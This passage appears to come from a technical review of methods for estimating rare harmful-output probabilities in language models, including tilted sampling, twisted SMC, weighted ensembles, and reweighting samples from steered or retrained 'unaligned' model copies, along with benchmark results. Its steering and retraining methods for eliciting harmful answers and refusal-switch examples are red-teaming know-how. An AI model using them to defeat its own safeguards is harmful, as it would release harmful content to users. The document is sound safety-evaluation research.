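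A test based on three million samples cannot detect a switch with a probability of 10⁻⁹, which could still dominate at greater lengths. The test also takes about as many samples as a rough direct estimate at 100 tokens, so it saves samples only if the fit is used for longer answers, where the test supports the predictions least well. Passing the test is a reason to trust the fit slightly beyond the held-out length, but not to extend it from 100 tokens to 1,000.

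When the test fails, it may help to treat the kinds of answer separately:

p = Σ over kinds of P(kind) × P(harmful | kind)

Text of one kind may be steady enough for a rate function to work, as the levelling off in Lyu and colleagues' measurements suggests. The first factor has to be estimated at the opening. If the first token determines the kind of text and the model's token probabilities are available, a single pass gives the probability of every possible first token. Each unusual token can then get its own share of the clones, weighted by its probability, so a one-in-a-million opening doesn't have to be sampled by chance. In practice, it takes several tokens to determine the kind, and a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion two-token openings, so this works only if a small number of openings account for most of the risk.

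## Population methods tested on language models

Cloning goes wrong when a partial completion's score doesn't predict its final weight well. A perfect predictor would remove this problem, and the population methods that researchers have tried on language models all approximate one.

### The perfect guide

Write φ(x) for the weight of a finished completion. This can be exp(λ s(x)), as in the tilted ensemble, or the judge's verdict h(x), in which case the average weight Z is the per-query harm probability itself. For a partial completion u, define

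ψ*(u) = average of φ(x) over the model's own continuations of u

Before the first token, ψ* equals Z. With the verdict as the weight, ψ*(u) is the probability that an answer beginning with u turns out harmful. Now change each next-token probability to

p*(token | u) = p(token | u) × ψ*(u + token) / ψ*(u)

The new probabilities add up to one, because ψ*(u) is the average of ψ* over the possible next tokens. When they are multiplied along a whole completion, each ψ* on top cancels the same ψ* underneath at the next step. Only the last one on top and the first one underneath remain:

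p*(x) = p(x) × φ(x) / Z

Generating text from left to right with these probabilities therefore samples the tilted ensemble exactly, without running a Markov chain or deleting clones. Mathematicians call this change of probabilities the Doob transform.

In the refusal-switch example, the Doob transform raises the probability of the rare first token from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶/(1.02×10⁻⁶), or about 98%. Plain cloning almost always misses this token. But computing ψ* after the first token requires knowing the harm probability in each mode.

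### Learning the guide

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* replaces ψ* with a learned twist function ψ. If q is the distribution that supplies the next token, each clone gets the weight

w = [p(token | u) / q(token | u)] × ψ(u + token) / ψ(u)

At the last token, the true φ(x) replaces ψ(u + token). The estimate of Z is unbiased however bad the twists are, as it is with a guide learned by feedback.

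The simplest choice for q is the unmodified model, but the paper says this may take many clones. It recommends making q proportional to p × ψ, which minimizes the variance of the weights at each step. With a perfect twist, this q is the Doob transform. Sampling from it requires a value of ψ for every token in the vocabulary, but a twist network, unlike a judge, can output them all at once. The network still adds computation that a sample count leaves out. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that each token then takes two forward passes, one for the model and one for the twist.

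The contrastive training method compares the beginnings of completions from the tilted ensemble with beginnings drawn from the model as reweighted by the current twists. Training raises ln ψ on the first set and lowers it on the second, and the two effects balance when the sets have the same distribution. The first set is hard to get because in practice it has to come from reweighting the current sampler's output, which may contain no harmful completions. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) confirm in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that learning becomes difficult when the target outputs are unlikely under the original model.

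Yang and colleagues tried a guide that needs no training. For each partial completion, they generated 20 continuations of two tokens and averaged the target token's log-probability over them. On 10 token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling, so they dropped it from their main comparisons. Two-token continuations probably give little information about a token that may appear much later. Learned twists can in principle account for tokens further ahead, but on the benchmark by Xun and colleagues they did no better than fine-tuning the model on harmful examples.

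### Bounds on ln Z

The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z is, on average over runs, a lower bound on ln Z. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* adds an upper bound, which requires an exact sample from the tilted ensemble.

The upper bound is easier to explain in a simpler version for importance sampling. There, Ẑ is the average weight of K completions, made up of K − 1 draws from the proposal and the exact sample. Compared with an ordinary run, including the exact sample multiplies the probability of each value of Ẑ by Ẑ/Z. The average of 1/Ẑ is then at most 1/Z, so the average of ln Ẑ is at least ln Z.

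Suppose p = 10⁻⁶, the verdict is the weight, and K = 1,000. With the unmodified model as the proposal, nearly every ordinary run gives 0, while a run with one harmful answer added gives 10⁻³. The true value lies between these estimates, but they are too far apart to be useful. With a proposal that produces harmful answers half the time and raises the probability of each by the same factor, both kinds of run give about 10⁻⁶. The paper shows that the gap between the bounds on ln Z also limits how far the sampler's output can be from the tilted ensemble. The gap can therefore be used to test whether a sampler has dropped whole kinds of output, which would not be visible in the sampler's own results.

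The bounds require an exact sample from the model's own distribution of harmful answers, which is hard to get when harm is rare. At p = 10⁻⁶, direct sampling finds one in about a million draws, and a harmful answer written by a person or produced with a jailbreak does not qualify. The bounds are most practical where p is large enough for direct sampling to check the estimate anyway. They could still yield more information from a large direct run that found only two or three harmful answers.

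### Training in stages

In August 2026, Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu, Brian Summa and Zizhan Zheng proposed Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo to get around the shortage of examples. As Xun and colleagues describe it, the method trains the twists towards completions with progressively higher classifier scores, following the same logic as splitting. For example, if one ordinary completion in ten reaches a modest score, 1,000 of them provide about 100 examples. Twists trained on these make such completions common, and some of the new ones will reach the next level. The levels affect only the twists, so badly chosen levels make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

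Staged training needs a graded score that rises as outputs get closer to harmful ones. In the refusal-switch example, training on ordinary answers with slightly more bad tokens would give the twists no information about the rare first token.

Two other groups use rising levels directly, on random inputs instead of random answers. Parulekar and Liu refresh their copies by moving the model's activations using the score's gradient. This works because activations, unlike tokens, are continuous and can be changed in small steps. Eshra and colleagues change one component of the input at a time, and keep the prompts and responses from each level as examples of increasingly severe behaviour.

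### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues avoid training by using weighted ensemble sampling, which only requires sorting partial completions into groups with similar prospects. This is easier than estimating ψ*. They call the feature that determines the groups a reaction coordinate. At each checkpoint, every group keeps its total weight but gets an equal share of the clones, drawn from its members with probability proportional to weight. The method comes from 1996 simulations of proteins binding to each other.

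Suppose one of eight clones has a promising opening. After one reallocation, four clones have the promising opening and four have ordinary ones. Each promising clone has weight 1/32 and each ordinary clone has weight 7/32, so the total is still 1. If two of the promising clones end up harmful and no others do, the estimate is 2/32, or about 6%. With direct sampling, the single promising clone would have given an estimate of either 0 or 12.5%.

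For large N, Liu and colleagues derive how much each group contributes to the variance. If a group holds a share π of the probability and gets a share α of the clones, its contribution is

(π²/α) × (U + V)

where V measures how much ψ* varies within the group and U measures how much it will change, on average, by the next checkpoint. Direct sampling has α = π, so its factor is just π. Now let ten groups each get a tenth of the clones. For a promising group with π = 10⁻⁴, the factor falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷. For the ordinary group, which has nearly all the probability, it rises from about 1 to 10. The method therefore loses to direct sampling if more than about a tenth of the uncertainty is in the ordinary group.

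### Results on toxic stories

The main test used a toxicity classifier and TinyStories-33M, a larger, four-layer relative of the model that Dorman and colleagues used. The model generated 20 tokens from a given opening, with a checkpoint every four tokens. The table shows the results for an opening about a girl and a strange cabinet, for which direct sampling gave a reference probability of 1.24×10⁻⁵. Every method had a budget of 14,336 samples per run. The twisted sampler and the method of Angell and colleagues, which reweights samples from a steered model, used 10,240 of these for training.

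| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24×10⁻⁵ | 2.9×10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sampling | 1.37×10⁻⁵ | 4.3×10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.5 (calculated) |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67×10⁻⁵ | 3.7×10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.6 (calculated) |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14×10⁻⁵ | 7.0×10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
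| Weighted ensemble, classifier only | 1.86×10⁻⁵ | 4.8×10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, layer 3, latest token | 1.19×10⁻⁵ | 2.9×10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Weighted ensemble, layers 3 and 4, latest token | 1.25×10⁻⁵ | 2.1×10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Weighted ensemble, layer 4, average of all tokens | 1.29×10⁻⁵ | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Liu and colleagues report efficiency only for the weighted ensemble. Their figures match the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance between runs. By the same calculation, both competing methods are less efficient than direct sampling. Even with the best weighted ensemble, the estimate from a single run has a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability.

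The paper also ranks the methods by how close their average estimate comes to the reference value, with errors from 1.0% to 72.8%. Most of these differences are noise, because the reference value has a relative error of about 28% and the average of 40 twisted runs has a standard error of about 55% of the true value. An error of 1.0% is therefore luck, and does not show that a method is better than one with an error of 10.5%. The number of runs is also in doubt, because the paper reports 40 per method, but none of the weighted ensemble's zero rates is possible with 40 runs, and all of them fit 34.

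Variance understates the usefulness of these methods in one respect. With 14,336 direct samples, the estimate is usually zero, and the smallest possible nonzero estimate is 7×10⁻⁵, more than five times the true value. The layer-4 weighted ensemble almost always gives a positive estimate. If its estimates are roughly log-normal, the typical one is about half the true value, which is close enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate. Under the same assumption, the twisted sampler's typical estimate would be about a third of its average.

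### Why the coordinates differ so much

Random groups do not move clones towards promising text, so the reallocations only add noise. Each of the four reallocations can add at most as much variance as direct sampling has in total, so the efficiency could fall to about a fifth, close to the reported 0.18.

The classifier's low efficiency probably comes from the stories it scores too low. It sorts stories by their score so far, with boundaries at the median, the top quarter, the top eighth and so on through eleven halvings, plus some fixed boundaries. The lower-scoring half of the stories gets at most about a twelfth of the clones, so each of these clones weighs at least six times as much as a direct sample. One that later turns toxic adds about 4×10⁻⁴ to the estimate, which is 34 times the true probability. This will happen occasionally, because many stories that will turn toxic still look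 harmless after four tokens. One such run in 40 would account for most of the spread.

The better variants use k-means clustering, which groups similar lists of numbers, on the language model's internal activations. These can differ between two openings that the classifier rates as equally harmless. The variants switch to the classifier at token 8, when there is more text to classify. Averaging the activations over all the tokens worked better than using only the latest token's, perhaps because the latest token's activations mostly concern what comes next, while the average retains more of the story.

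Using activations may not improve the estimate for every query. For an opening about a rhinoceros in a forest, the reference probability was 4.39×10⁻⁵. The classifier-only version averaged 4.41×10⁻⁵, and three versions with activations averaged between 3.76×10⁻⁵ and 4.30×10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues conclude that the average activation in the model's final layer is comparatively reliable across their tests. This is a reasonable default, but they reached it by comparing many combinations of layer, averaging method and switch point against known answers. For this model, running one combination 40 times takes about 573,000 samples, so comparing two takes more than the million direct samples used to calculate the reference value.

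### Changing the definition of harm

The weighted ensemble had its clearest advantage when Liu and colleagues reused samples from the rhinoceros opening for a lower toxicity threshold. The lowest threshold raised the reference probability to 2.89×10⁻⁴. The weighted ensemble's estimates were within 2% of this reference with activations and within 14% with the classifier alone, while both competitors' estimates were about 60% too low. The reference is based on about 300 toxic stories, so the gap between the weighted ensemble and its competitors is much larger than the noise.

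Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on reusing samples. If newly included completions make up a share ρ of the enlarged event, and the old proposal produces them with probability η, then for N independent samples

(relative error)² ≥ (ρ²/η − 1)/N

Here ρ is about 0.85. To reach a relative error of 10% with 4,096 samples, the old proposal would have to produce the newly included stories at least 1.7% of the time. Training a proposal to exceed a high threshold does nothing to ensure that it produces them this often.

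The paper goes further and argues that an ideal proposal for the old event can never be reused, because it gives the new region zero probability. This is true of a proposal that produces only the old event, but an exponential tilt never reduces a probability to zero. Dorman and colleagues also limit how large any weight can get by adding direct samples to the pool. The weighted ensemble is similarly protected because the ordinary groups always keep a share of the clones.

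### Results on harmful answers

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests from StrongREJECT on Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each method five times with 1,024 samples per run, of which the competing methods used 768 for training. The weighted ensemble grouped early text by the average activation in the final layer. They used 10,000 direct samples as the reference.

| Type of request | Reference probability | Weighted ensemble | Twisted sampling | Harmful answers expected in 1,024 direct samples | Harmful answers per weighted-ensemble run |
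|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59×10⁻² | 2.23×10⁻² | 1.18×10⁻² | 27 | 30 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79×10⁻² | 3.19×10⁻² | 0.79×10⁻² | 39 | 24 |
| Illegal goods | 2.5×10⁻³ | 3.14×10⁻³ | 0 | 2.6 | 6 |

The weighted ensemble was closer to the reference than either competitor for all three types. However, the paper does not compare it with direct sampling on the same budget, which would probably have done better for disinformation and for hate and harassment. For disinformation, the weighted ensemble found about as many harmful answers as direct sampling would have, but their weights were so uneven that the answers were equivalent to only about six equally weighted ones. For hate and harassment, it found fewer than direct sampling would have. It seems to have helped only with illegal goods, the rarest of the three.

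The twisted sampler produced harmful answers less often than the unmodified model. For disinformation, 1.56% of its answers were harmful, compared with 2.59% from the unmodified model, and for illegal goods it produced none in five runs. Too little training is a likely reason, at least for illegal goods, where 768 ordinary answers would contain about two harmful ones. The twists might have worked with more training, so this result is weak evidence against the method.

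None of these three probabilities is low enough to need a special method, since a few thousand direct samples would estimate each reasonably well. The only test in this comparison with a probability around 10⁻⁵ used 20-token children's stories and a classifier threshold. Toxicity in a story can build up word by word, so the reallocations can favor stories that are already becoming toxic. A chat model's refusal often depends on the first few tokens, and the weighted ensemble draws these directly from the unmodified model. With 14,336 clones, it will usually miss an opening that occurs once in a million answers, and copying cannot recover an opening that no clone has. A twist can make a rare opening more common, but only after it has learned in training that the opening leads to harm.

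### Costs outside the sample count

The comparison on stories counts the training samples, which is fair for a single estimate. Without them, each competitor used only 4,096 samples, and efficiency relative to direct sampling rises to about 1.6 for twisted sampling and 2.2 for the method of Angell and colleagues. The second figure is about the same as that of the best weighted ensemble. A trained sampler could therefore be worthwhile if the same training serves many estimates, for instance when one query needs a much more precise answer or when a single twist works for a whole set of queries.

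The methods also differ in how much computation each sample takes. Training a twist requires gradients as well as generated text. The weighted ensemble requires no training, and Liu and colleagues found that it took less time than its competitors with similar GPU use. But it has to group the clones at every checkpoint, and the classifier-only version scores each story five times instead of once. If the judge is a large language model, the extra scoring could take more compute than generating the answers. The versions that use activations avoid some of this scoring but need access to the model's internals, which companies selling access to closed models rarely provide.

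## Reweighting samples from a steered or retrained model

The main alternative to tilting is to change the model itself. A researcher alters a copy of the model to give harmful answers often, samples completions from the copy, and weights each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. The completions are independent, so no Markov chain can get stuck and no population can lose its ancestral diversity. The method also doesn't require estimating Z(λ), because both models give a probability for every token, but the difficulty is in the weights.

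### Why the weights vary so much

Write q for the altered model's distribution over completions. The importance weight of a completion is

w(x) = p(x | c) / q(x | c)

Both probabilities are products over tokens, so w is a product of per-token ratios. As with tilted samples, the estimate is the average of w(x) × h(x; c). It is unbiased if the altered model can produce every harmful completion that the original can.

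Small differences between the models add up over a long text. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2, independently across tokens. Then log w has a standard deviation of 2 after 100 tokens and 4 after 400. If log w is normally distributed and every sample is harmful, reaching a 10% relative error takes about 5,400 samples at 100 tokens and about 890 million at 400.

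### The exp(KL) rule

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derived a general rule for how many samples such an estimate needs. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Let p_harm be the original model's distribution restricted to harmful completions, which is the ideal proposal. For a rare event the relevant divergence is

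D = average of ln(p_harm(x) / q(x)), over x drawn from p_harm

and the estimate needs roughly exp(D) samples. The unit of D is the nat, and each extra nat multiplies the requirement by e ≈ 2.7. If the model is left unaltered, D is ln(1/p) and the rule gives 1/p samples, the number at which direct sampling expects its first hit.

At 10 nats the rule gives about 22,000 samples. For a harm probability of 10⁻⁶, direct sampling has a divergence of 13.8 nats, so it would need about 45 times as many samples as this altered model. Over a 100-token text, 10 nats is only 0.1 nats per token, which means that the altered model gives the tokens of harmful answers about 10% less probability than the ideal proposal does. With the same gap per token, a 500-token text would have a divergence of 50 nats and need about 5×10²¹ samples.

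The divergence has two parts. If the altered model gives harmful answers a share r of the time, then

D = D(p_harm ‖ q_harm) + ln(1/r)

where q_harm is the altered model restricted to harmful completions. A model that is harmful half the time loses only 0.7 nats to the second term. The other 9.3 of the 10 nats would come from writing harmful answers in the wrong proportions.

The rule marks where estimates start to be usable, and precision costs more. In the toy example with 100 tokens, tilted to a bad-token rate of 0.3, D is about 1.7 nats and the rule gives 6 samples, while a 10% error takes about 600. (Chatterjee and Diaconis give 1.7×10²⁸ samples for a similar case, at least 90 heads in 100 fair tosses with samples drawn at a heads rate of 0.9. That figure is a slip. D is about 1.65 nats there, so the rule gives about five samples.)

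*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that shows when the rule is too optimistic. A harmful completion's relative weight is its weight divided by p. The estimate converges only if the number of samples is far larger than the relative weight of nearly every harmful completion the original model would write. If every completion from the altered model is harmful, the log-weights are normally distributed, and D is 10 nats, then half of the original model's harmful completions have relative weights above 22,000. In that case, a typical run of 22,000 samples would return less than half of the true probability, and a typical run would need on the order of a hundred million samples to come within 10% of it.

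Using too few samples usually makes the model look safer than it is, and the sample variance of the weights gives little warning. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any error tolerance there is a sample size at which a variance check will probably pass, however much the two distributions differ. They suggest measuring the heaviest sample's share of the total weight, averaging it over repeated runs, and accepting the estimate if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. This check can also accept a bad estimate, because it uses only the weights of the samples drawn.

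### Steering the model

Angell and colleagues make their unsafe copy by activation steering, which shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction while it generates text. A stronger shift produces harmful answers more often, but those answers are less like the original model's harmful answers, so the weights become more uneven.

One way to keep the steered model close to the original is to mix their probabilities at every token, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the steered model. The ratio of a token's original probability to its mixed probability then can't exceed 1/α. But a completion's weight is the product of these ratios, so at α = 0.5 it could still reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, after 100 tokens. Choosing one of the two models at random for each completion would limit the weight much more tightly, to at most 2 if half the completions come from the original.

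The second refinement is to switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. Every later ratio is then 1, so the weight of a 400-token answer can depend on only its first 20 tokens. This suits refusals, which often depend on the first few words, but it doesn't help when the original model goes back to refusing after the switch.

Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the mixing weight and the switching point. They draw completions under randomly chosen settings, then pick the setting that gives the harmful completions the highest importance-weighted average log-probability. In principle this minimises D, the divergence that sets the sample requirement. But the average includes only the harmful completions they drew, so a kind of harm that never appeared in those draws doesn't affect the choice. They select one setting per model using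 10% of the queries, then apply it to all the queries.

They report that estimates from 500 to 1,000 reweighted samples per query agree closely with direct sampling from 10,000, which they describe as 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In their example, they estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They also tested two models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, with 20 queries for each trait. Reweighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer trait, sycophancy.

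### How far the checks reach

The reference values, each based on 10,000 samples, are too noisy to confirm much about the accuracy of the estimates for rare outputs. At a probability of 10⁻⁴ their relative error is 100%, so agreement shows only that the estimate's order of magnitude is plausible. At 10⁻² the error is about 10%, which is small enough for a meaningful comparison, but direct sampling is already practical at that probability.

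Angell and colleagues also left out every query whose reference value was zero. According to their repeated-sampling counts, this removes about a quarter of the queries for Llama-3.1-8B and nearly three quarters for Phi-4. The published comparison can therefore miss overestimates. If reweighting gave 10⁻³ for a query with no harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples, the estimate would almost certainly be too high, but the query would be excluded. The exclusion can also make good estimates look bad. A query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it does, it stays in the comparison with a reference value of at least 10⁻⁴, and an accurate estimate looks at least ten times too low.

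A third choice, the floor on estimates, affects the comparison with small direct samples. The researchers raised all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ before computing the average error on a logarithmic scale. With 1,000 direct samples and a probability of 10⁻⁴, nine runs in ten produce no harmful outputs, and each of these counts as a hundredfold underestimate. Direct sampling's average error would have been larger with a lower floor and smaller with a higher one.

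The smallest estimates can't be checked by direct sampling. For a query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5.0×10⁻¹². If that is correct, direct sampling would need 2×10¹¹ completions to expect a single hit. An unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so p is above 2.5×10⁻¹³ with 95% confidence. The estimate gives no comparable upper bound, because a sample that missed the original model's usual way of answering harmfully could produce the same tiny number. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate on this query is exactly zero, which must be wrong because the model gives every token some probability.

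The method requires access to the model's weights and the probability of each completion under both models. Angell and colleagues suggest extending it to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their formula includes the reasoning in each sample's weight even if the judge reads only the answer. If the gap between the two models were 0.01 nats per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would add another 10 nats.

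### Retraining the model

Steering needs examples of the behaviour to find a direction, and the cross-entropy method needs harmful samples to choose a setting. Yang and colleagues avoid both by retraining the copy with a graded score. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, repeatedly samples from the current copy and adjusts its weights to increase

average score − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where the second term penalises drifting away from the original model. (They write λ for the penalty strength, which is β here because λ is the tilt.) The penalty has to change during training. If it is too weak, the copy concentrates on a few ways of producing the event, and if it is too strong, the event stays rare. The software therefore monitors the effective sample size of the weights and raises β when it falls below a target. After training, the researchers draw fresh completions and reweight them.

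This objective is closely related to tilting. If the score s(x) depends only on the completion, then substituting the formula for the tilted ensemble with λ = 1/β turns the objective into

β × ln Z(λ) − β × KL(q ‖ p_λ)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest when q equals p_λ, so the optimum of KL-penalised fine-tuning is the tilted ensemble. Real training only approximates this optimum, and the score in Iterative Unalignment also depends on the copy's own token probabilities, so its optimum is not exactly a tilted ensemble. Neither problem biases the estimate, because the weights use the copy's actual probabilities.

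Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token. Reference values for these events can be accurate even at a probability of 10⁻⁹, because every ordinary completion provides information when the model's probability of writing the token is added up at each step until the token first appears. The rarest reference values they report for these events had relative errors of about 1%, far smaller than in the tests on harmful answers.

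Their standard of accuracy is looser. The table shows how many samples each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling meets this standard with about 3/p samples, enough for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

| Event (GPT-2 Small) | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from the retrained copy | Gain after counting all computation |
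|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" in that order, 10 tokens | 2.6×10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, 10 tokens | 1.25×10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| The same three in any order, 10 tokens | 3.7×10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| One rare token, 50 tokens (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |

Training takes 38,400 completions for each single-token event, plus the gradient computations, so the method is wasteful for common events. For rare events, the number of samples needed from the copy grows much more slowly than 1/p as p falls. Although the any-order event is more common than the fixed-order one, it needed more samples because the copy has to cover every order in roughly the right proportions.

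These are the best verified results at such low probabilities, and they show that a retrained copy can work where plain counting fails. But the researchers knew which token to promote, and the texts were at most 50 tokens long. Even in this setting, the gains were smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2. A harmful answer to a chat query can take many forms over hundreds of tokens, and no one has a score that is as informative for all of them.

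The penalty also measures divergence from the copy to the original, whereas the number of samples needed depends on divergence from the original to the copy. Suppose the original's harmful answers come in two equally likely kinds, and the copy produces only the first kind, with the same relative probabilities as the original. Among harmful answers, the divergence from the copy to the original is only ln 2, about 0.7 nats, but the divergence from the original to the copy is infinite, and the estimate is half the true value however many samples one draws.

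### Extrapolating along a path between models

Logit Path Extrapolation, which Pernice and Aranguri proposed in 2026, samples from altered models but does not reweight the samples. It measures the rate of the behaviour at several points where it is common enough to count, along a path between two models, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate. Extending the line estimates the rate at a point where the behaviour is too rare to count.

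*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reduces the labelling to a single batch. The number α is the position on the path, with one model at −1, the other at 0, and amplified versions above 0. The slope of the line at a given point is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the harmful completions generated there increase with α. This rate can be computed from the token probabilities recorded during generation, so one batch gives both the height of the line and its slope.

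For example, suppose 5% of answers are harmful at α = 2 and the slope is 5 nats per unit of α. Extrapolating the line to α = 0 gives a probability of 0.05 × exp(−10), or 2.3×10⁻⁶. Now suppose harmful answers also arise in a second way, with a probability of 10⁻⁵ at every α. This contribution is too small to notice next to the 5% at α = 2, but it raises the true probability at α = 0 to about 1.2×10⁻⁵, roughly five times the extrapolated value.

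If the log-probabilities of two routes to a harmful output are each linear in α, the log of their combined probability curves upwards, so a tangent drawn where one route dominates underestimates it elsewhere. Extrapolating in α avoids the exp(KL) sample requirement, but more samples cannot correct the error caused by this curvature. The method has the same trade-off as extrapolating a rate function to longer texts, and it also needs to be tested at a point held out from the fit.

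### PosteriorBench

Xun and colleagues, most of them at the research lab Transluce, built PosteriorBench to measure how closely altered versions of a model reproduce the original's rare behaviour. They drew 50 million responses of at most 50 tokens to each of 20 real user prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model. They used simple text rules to label seven behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. They then chose 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with the behaviour's probability ranging from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

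For each task, a method builds a sampler whose responses must show the behaviour at least 10% of the time. The benchmark compares the responses that show the behaviour, called hits, with the original model's hits, using the KL divergence in both directions. Forward KL, from the original to the sampler, is high when the sampler misses hits that the original would write. Reverse KL is high when the sampler writes hits that the original almost never would. The benchmark measures compute as the number of inferences used to build the sampler, where one inference means generating or scoring one response.

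No method produced faithful samples with few inferences. Methods without training, such as choosing among system prompts or steering, stopped improving at about 10⁵ inferences. Plain fine-tuning on hits collected by direct sampling kept improving and matched them at about 10⁶. None of the more elaborate training methods beat plain fine-tuning with the same number of inferences, apart from one narrow exception at the largest number tested. The size of these differences can be seen in one task, with probability 5.6×10⁻⁵, in which the model explains the phrase "get sandbagged" and swears.

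| Sampler | Inferences to build | Forward KL (capped at 50 nats) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on collected hits | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Selected system prompt | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The example from the steered model is mostly garbled text containing a swear word. It counts as a hit, but the original model would practically never write it. By the exp(KL) rule, reweighting would need at least 8×10¹⁰ samples from the selected prompt, compared with 18,000 for direct sampling. The fine-tuned sampler is much closer to the original model, but using its 3.7 million inferences for direct sampling instead would give about 200 hits and a relative error of 7%.

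The same problem appears when the samplers estimate probabilities across all 21 tasks. Without mixing in the original model, the lowest average error was 1.4 nats, or a factor of about four, which fine-tuning reached with its largest budget of roughly four million inferences. Direct sampling with that budget would have an error of about 16% even on the rarest task. The best methods without training were off by 3 to 4.5 nats, or a factor of 20 to 90. The compute needed to build them depends much less on rarity, so they could still give rough estimates, likely too low, for behaviours too rare to measure by direct sampling.

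PosteriorBench also provides a good test of the sample-size rule. Xun and colleagues made an estimate from 960 draws for each of 4,968 samplers that passed the 10% threshold. For the 1,394 samplers that required fewer than 960 draws under the rule, the median estimate was only 7% too low. Most of the other estimates were also too low, and the error grew with the number of draws the rule required.

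Mixing with the original model and switching back to it reduced both divergences for every method that Xun and colleagues tried them on, which supports those parts of Angell and colleagues' design. Steering did poorly, and its success depended on the behaviour. Across a wider set of 108 combinations, steering always reached the threshold for swearing and Chinese characters but never for goblins. Refusal may be easier to steer, because changing the first few tokens can be enough and the original model can write the rest. The benchmark doesn't test this, since none of its 21 tasks involves a refused request.

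Methods that need no training still had high divergences on two larger models with about 30 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two behaviours that require a language model to judge longer answers, of up to 2,048 tokens, even though both behaviours had probabilities above 10⁻⁴.

The results provide little direct evidence about tilting, because the benchmark excludes methods that need a graded score. They show how much computation it takes to learn a rare behaviour from hits alone, which a graded score is meant to make unnecessary. They do not show that such scores exist for most harms, or that a Markov chain could sample the tilted ensemble in reasonable time. The benchmark's current rules would exclude such a chain, because they limit a sampler to two inferences per response and require it to be able to compute the probability of any response.

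The published responses could still be used to test a score before anyone builds a sampler. For an exact tilted ensemble, the divergence that sets the sample requirement is

D = ln Z(λ) − ln p − λ × (average score of the harmful completions)

The labelled responses give p and the average score of the hits, and 50 million ordinary responses are enough to estimate Z(λ) for moderate tilts. If D is close to ln(1/p) at all of these tilts, tilting by that score would be barely more efficient than direct sampling, even with a perfect sampler.

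## Checking and reporting an estimate

Researchers cannot check an estimate of 10⁻⁸ by counting, because that would require the many samples the method is meant to avoid. They therefore start with events common enough to count and then move to rarer ones.

### Starting with events that direct sampling can measure

The first test keeps the query, the sampler and the judge, but lowers the threshold for harm. With the five-step judge that Angell and colleagues use, an evaluator could lower it from 0.75 to 0.25. If direct sampling finds 400 answers that meet the lower threshold, the reference value has a relative error of 5%, about the standard Xun and colleagues used to build their benchmark. A clear mismatch between the estimate and the reference value usually means a mistake in the software, such as a missing length factor, a wrong sign in the tilt, or sampling settings that differ from the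 product's.

If someone adjusts a sampler until it matches the reference values, the match is no longer evidence that the sampler is accurate. Parulekar and Liu tuned their splitting method on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and tested it on rarer events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They also developed it on four kinds of input and kept four others for the final test.

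The next step is to raise the threshold to 0.5, then 0.75, and compare the estimates with direct sampling as long as direct sampling still finds hits. This exposes samplers that work only while the event is fairly common. For example, the Markov chain in Yang and colleagues' test was accurate near a probability of 6×10⁻⁴ but found nothing at 2×10⁻⁶. Each threshold needs its own run, because samples aimed at a high threshold can badly underestimate the probability of passing a lower one.

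An answer that scores 0.25 may be vague help, which the model might produce in a different way from full instructions. It is useful to also run the same sampler on a rare word in answers to the same query, because token probabilities can give an accurate reference value even at 10⁻⁹. This tests whether the sampler works for events that are rare enough, but not whether it works for harmful answers.

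### Comparing two samplers

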